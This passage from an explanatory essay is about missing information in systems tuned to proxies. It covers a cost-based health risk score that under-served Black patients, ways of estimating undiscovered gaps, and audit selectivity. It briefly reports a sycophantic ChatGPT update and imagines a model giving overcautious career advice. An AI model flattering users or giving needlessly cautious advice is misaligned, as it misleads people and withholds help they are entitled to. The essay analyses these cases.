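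The other two causes were a software bug and an instruction to write shorter answers. Neither involved learning from preferences, but they show some limits of using complaints as a warning system. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback and could not reproduce the problems in its own evaluations. It had tested the length instruction for weeks without finding a problem. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance.

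### A health score that predicted cost

In a well-known medical case, the missing information was an outcome the designers valued, rather than anybody's taste. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It did not use race as an input.

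The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and at that threshold Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

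The researchers found this by comparing the scores with diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records, separately by race. More tests of the cost predictions would not have revealed it, because those predictions were accurate. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. The repair was fairly easy because records of patients' health already existed.

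### How many gaps remain undiscovered

We know of these cases because someone found the gap and reported it, so we cannot infer from them how common such gaps are. Five known omissions could be five of six or five of 500.

In principle, two separate searches could give an estimate of the total number of omissions. Suppose one team examines a group of systems and finds 20 omissions, a second team finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's omissions. If the searches are independent and all omissions are equally easy to find, it has also found about a quarter of the total, so the total is about 60. In practice, an omission that is easy for one team to find is usually easy for the other, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out omissions that neither team's data could reveal.

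The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Hanna and colleagues became interested in seaweed partly because few farmers elsewhere in Indonesia had followed advice about pod size, so the 86% figure does not apply to farming in general. The ChatGPT update was sycophantic enough for people to notice in a single conversation, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A model that gave everyone slightly overcautious career advice might never produce a complaint.

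Audits that fix their questions in advance are less selective, because researchers can report the answers whatever they turn out to be. The 2023 Twitter audit did this, and its overall result was mildly favorable to the algorithm. But users could rate only the 20 or so tweets they were shown, so researchers could not tell from their answers whether they would have preferred something in neither feed.
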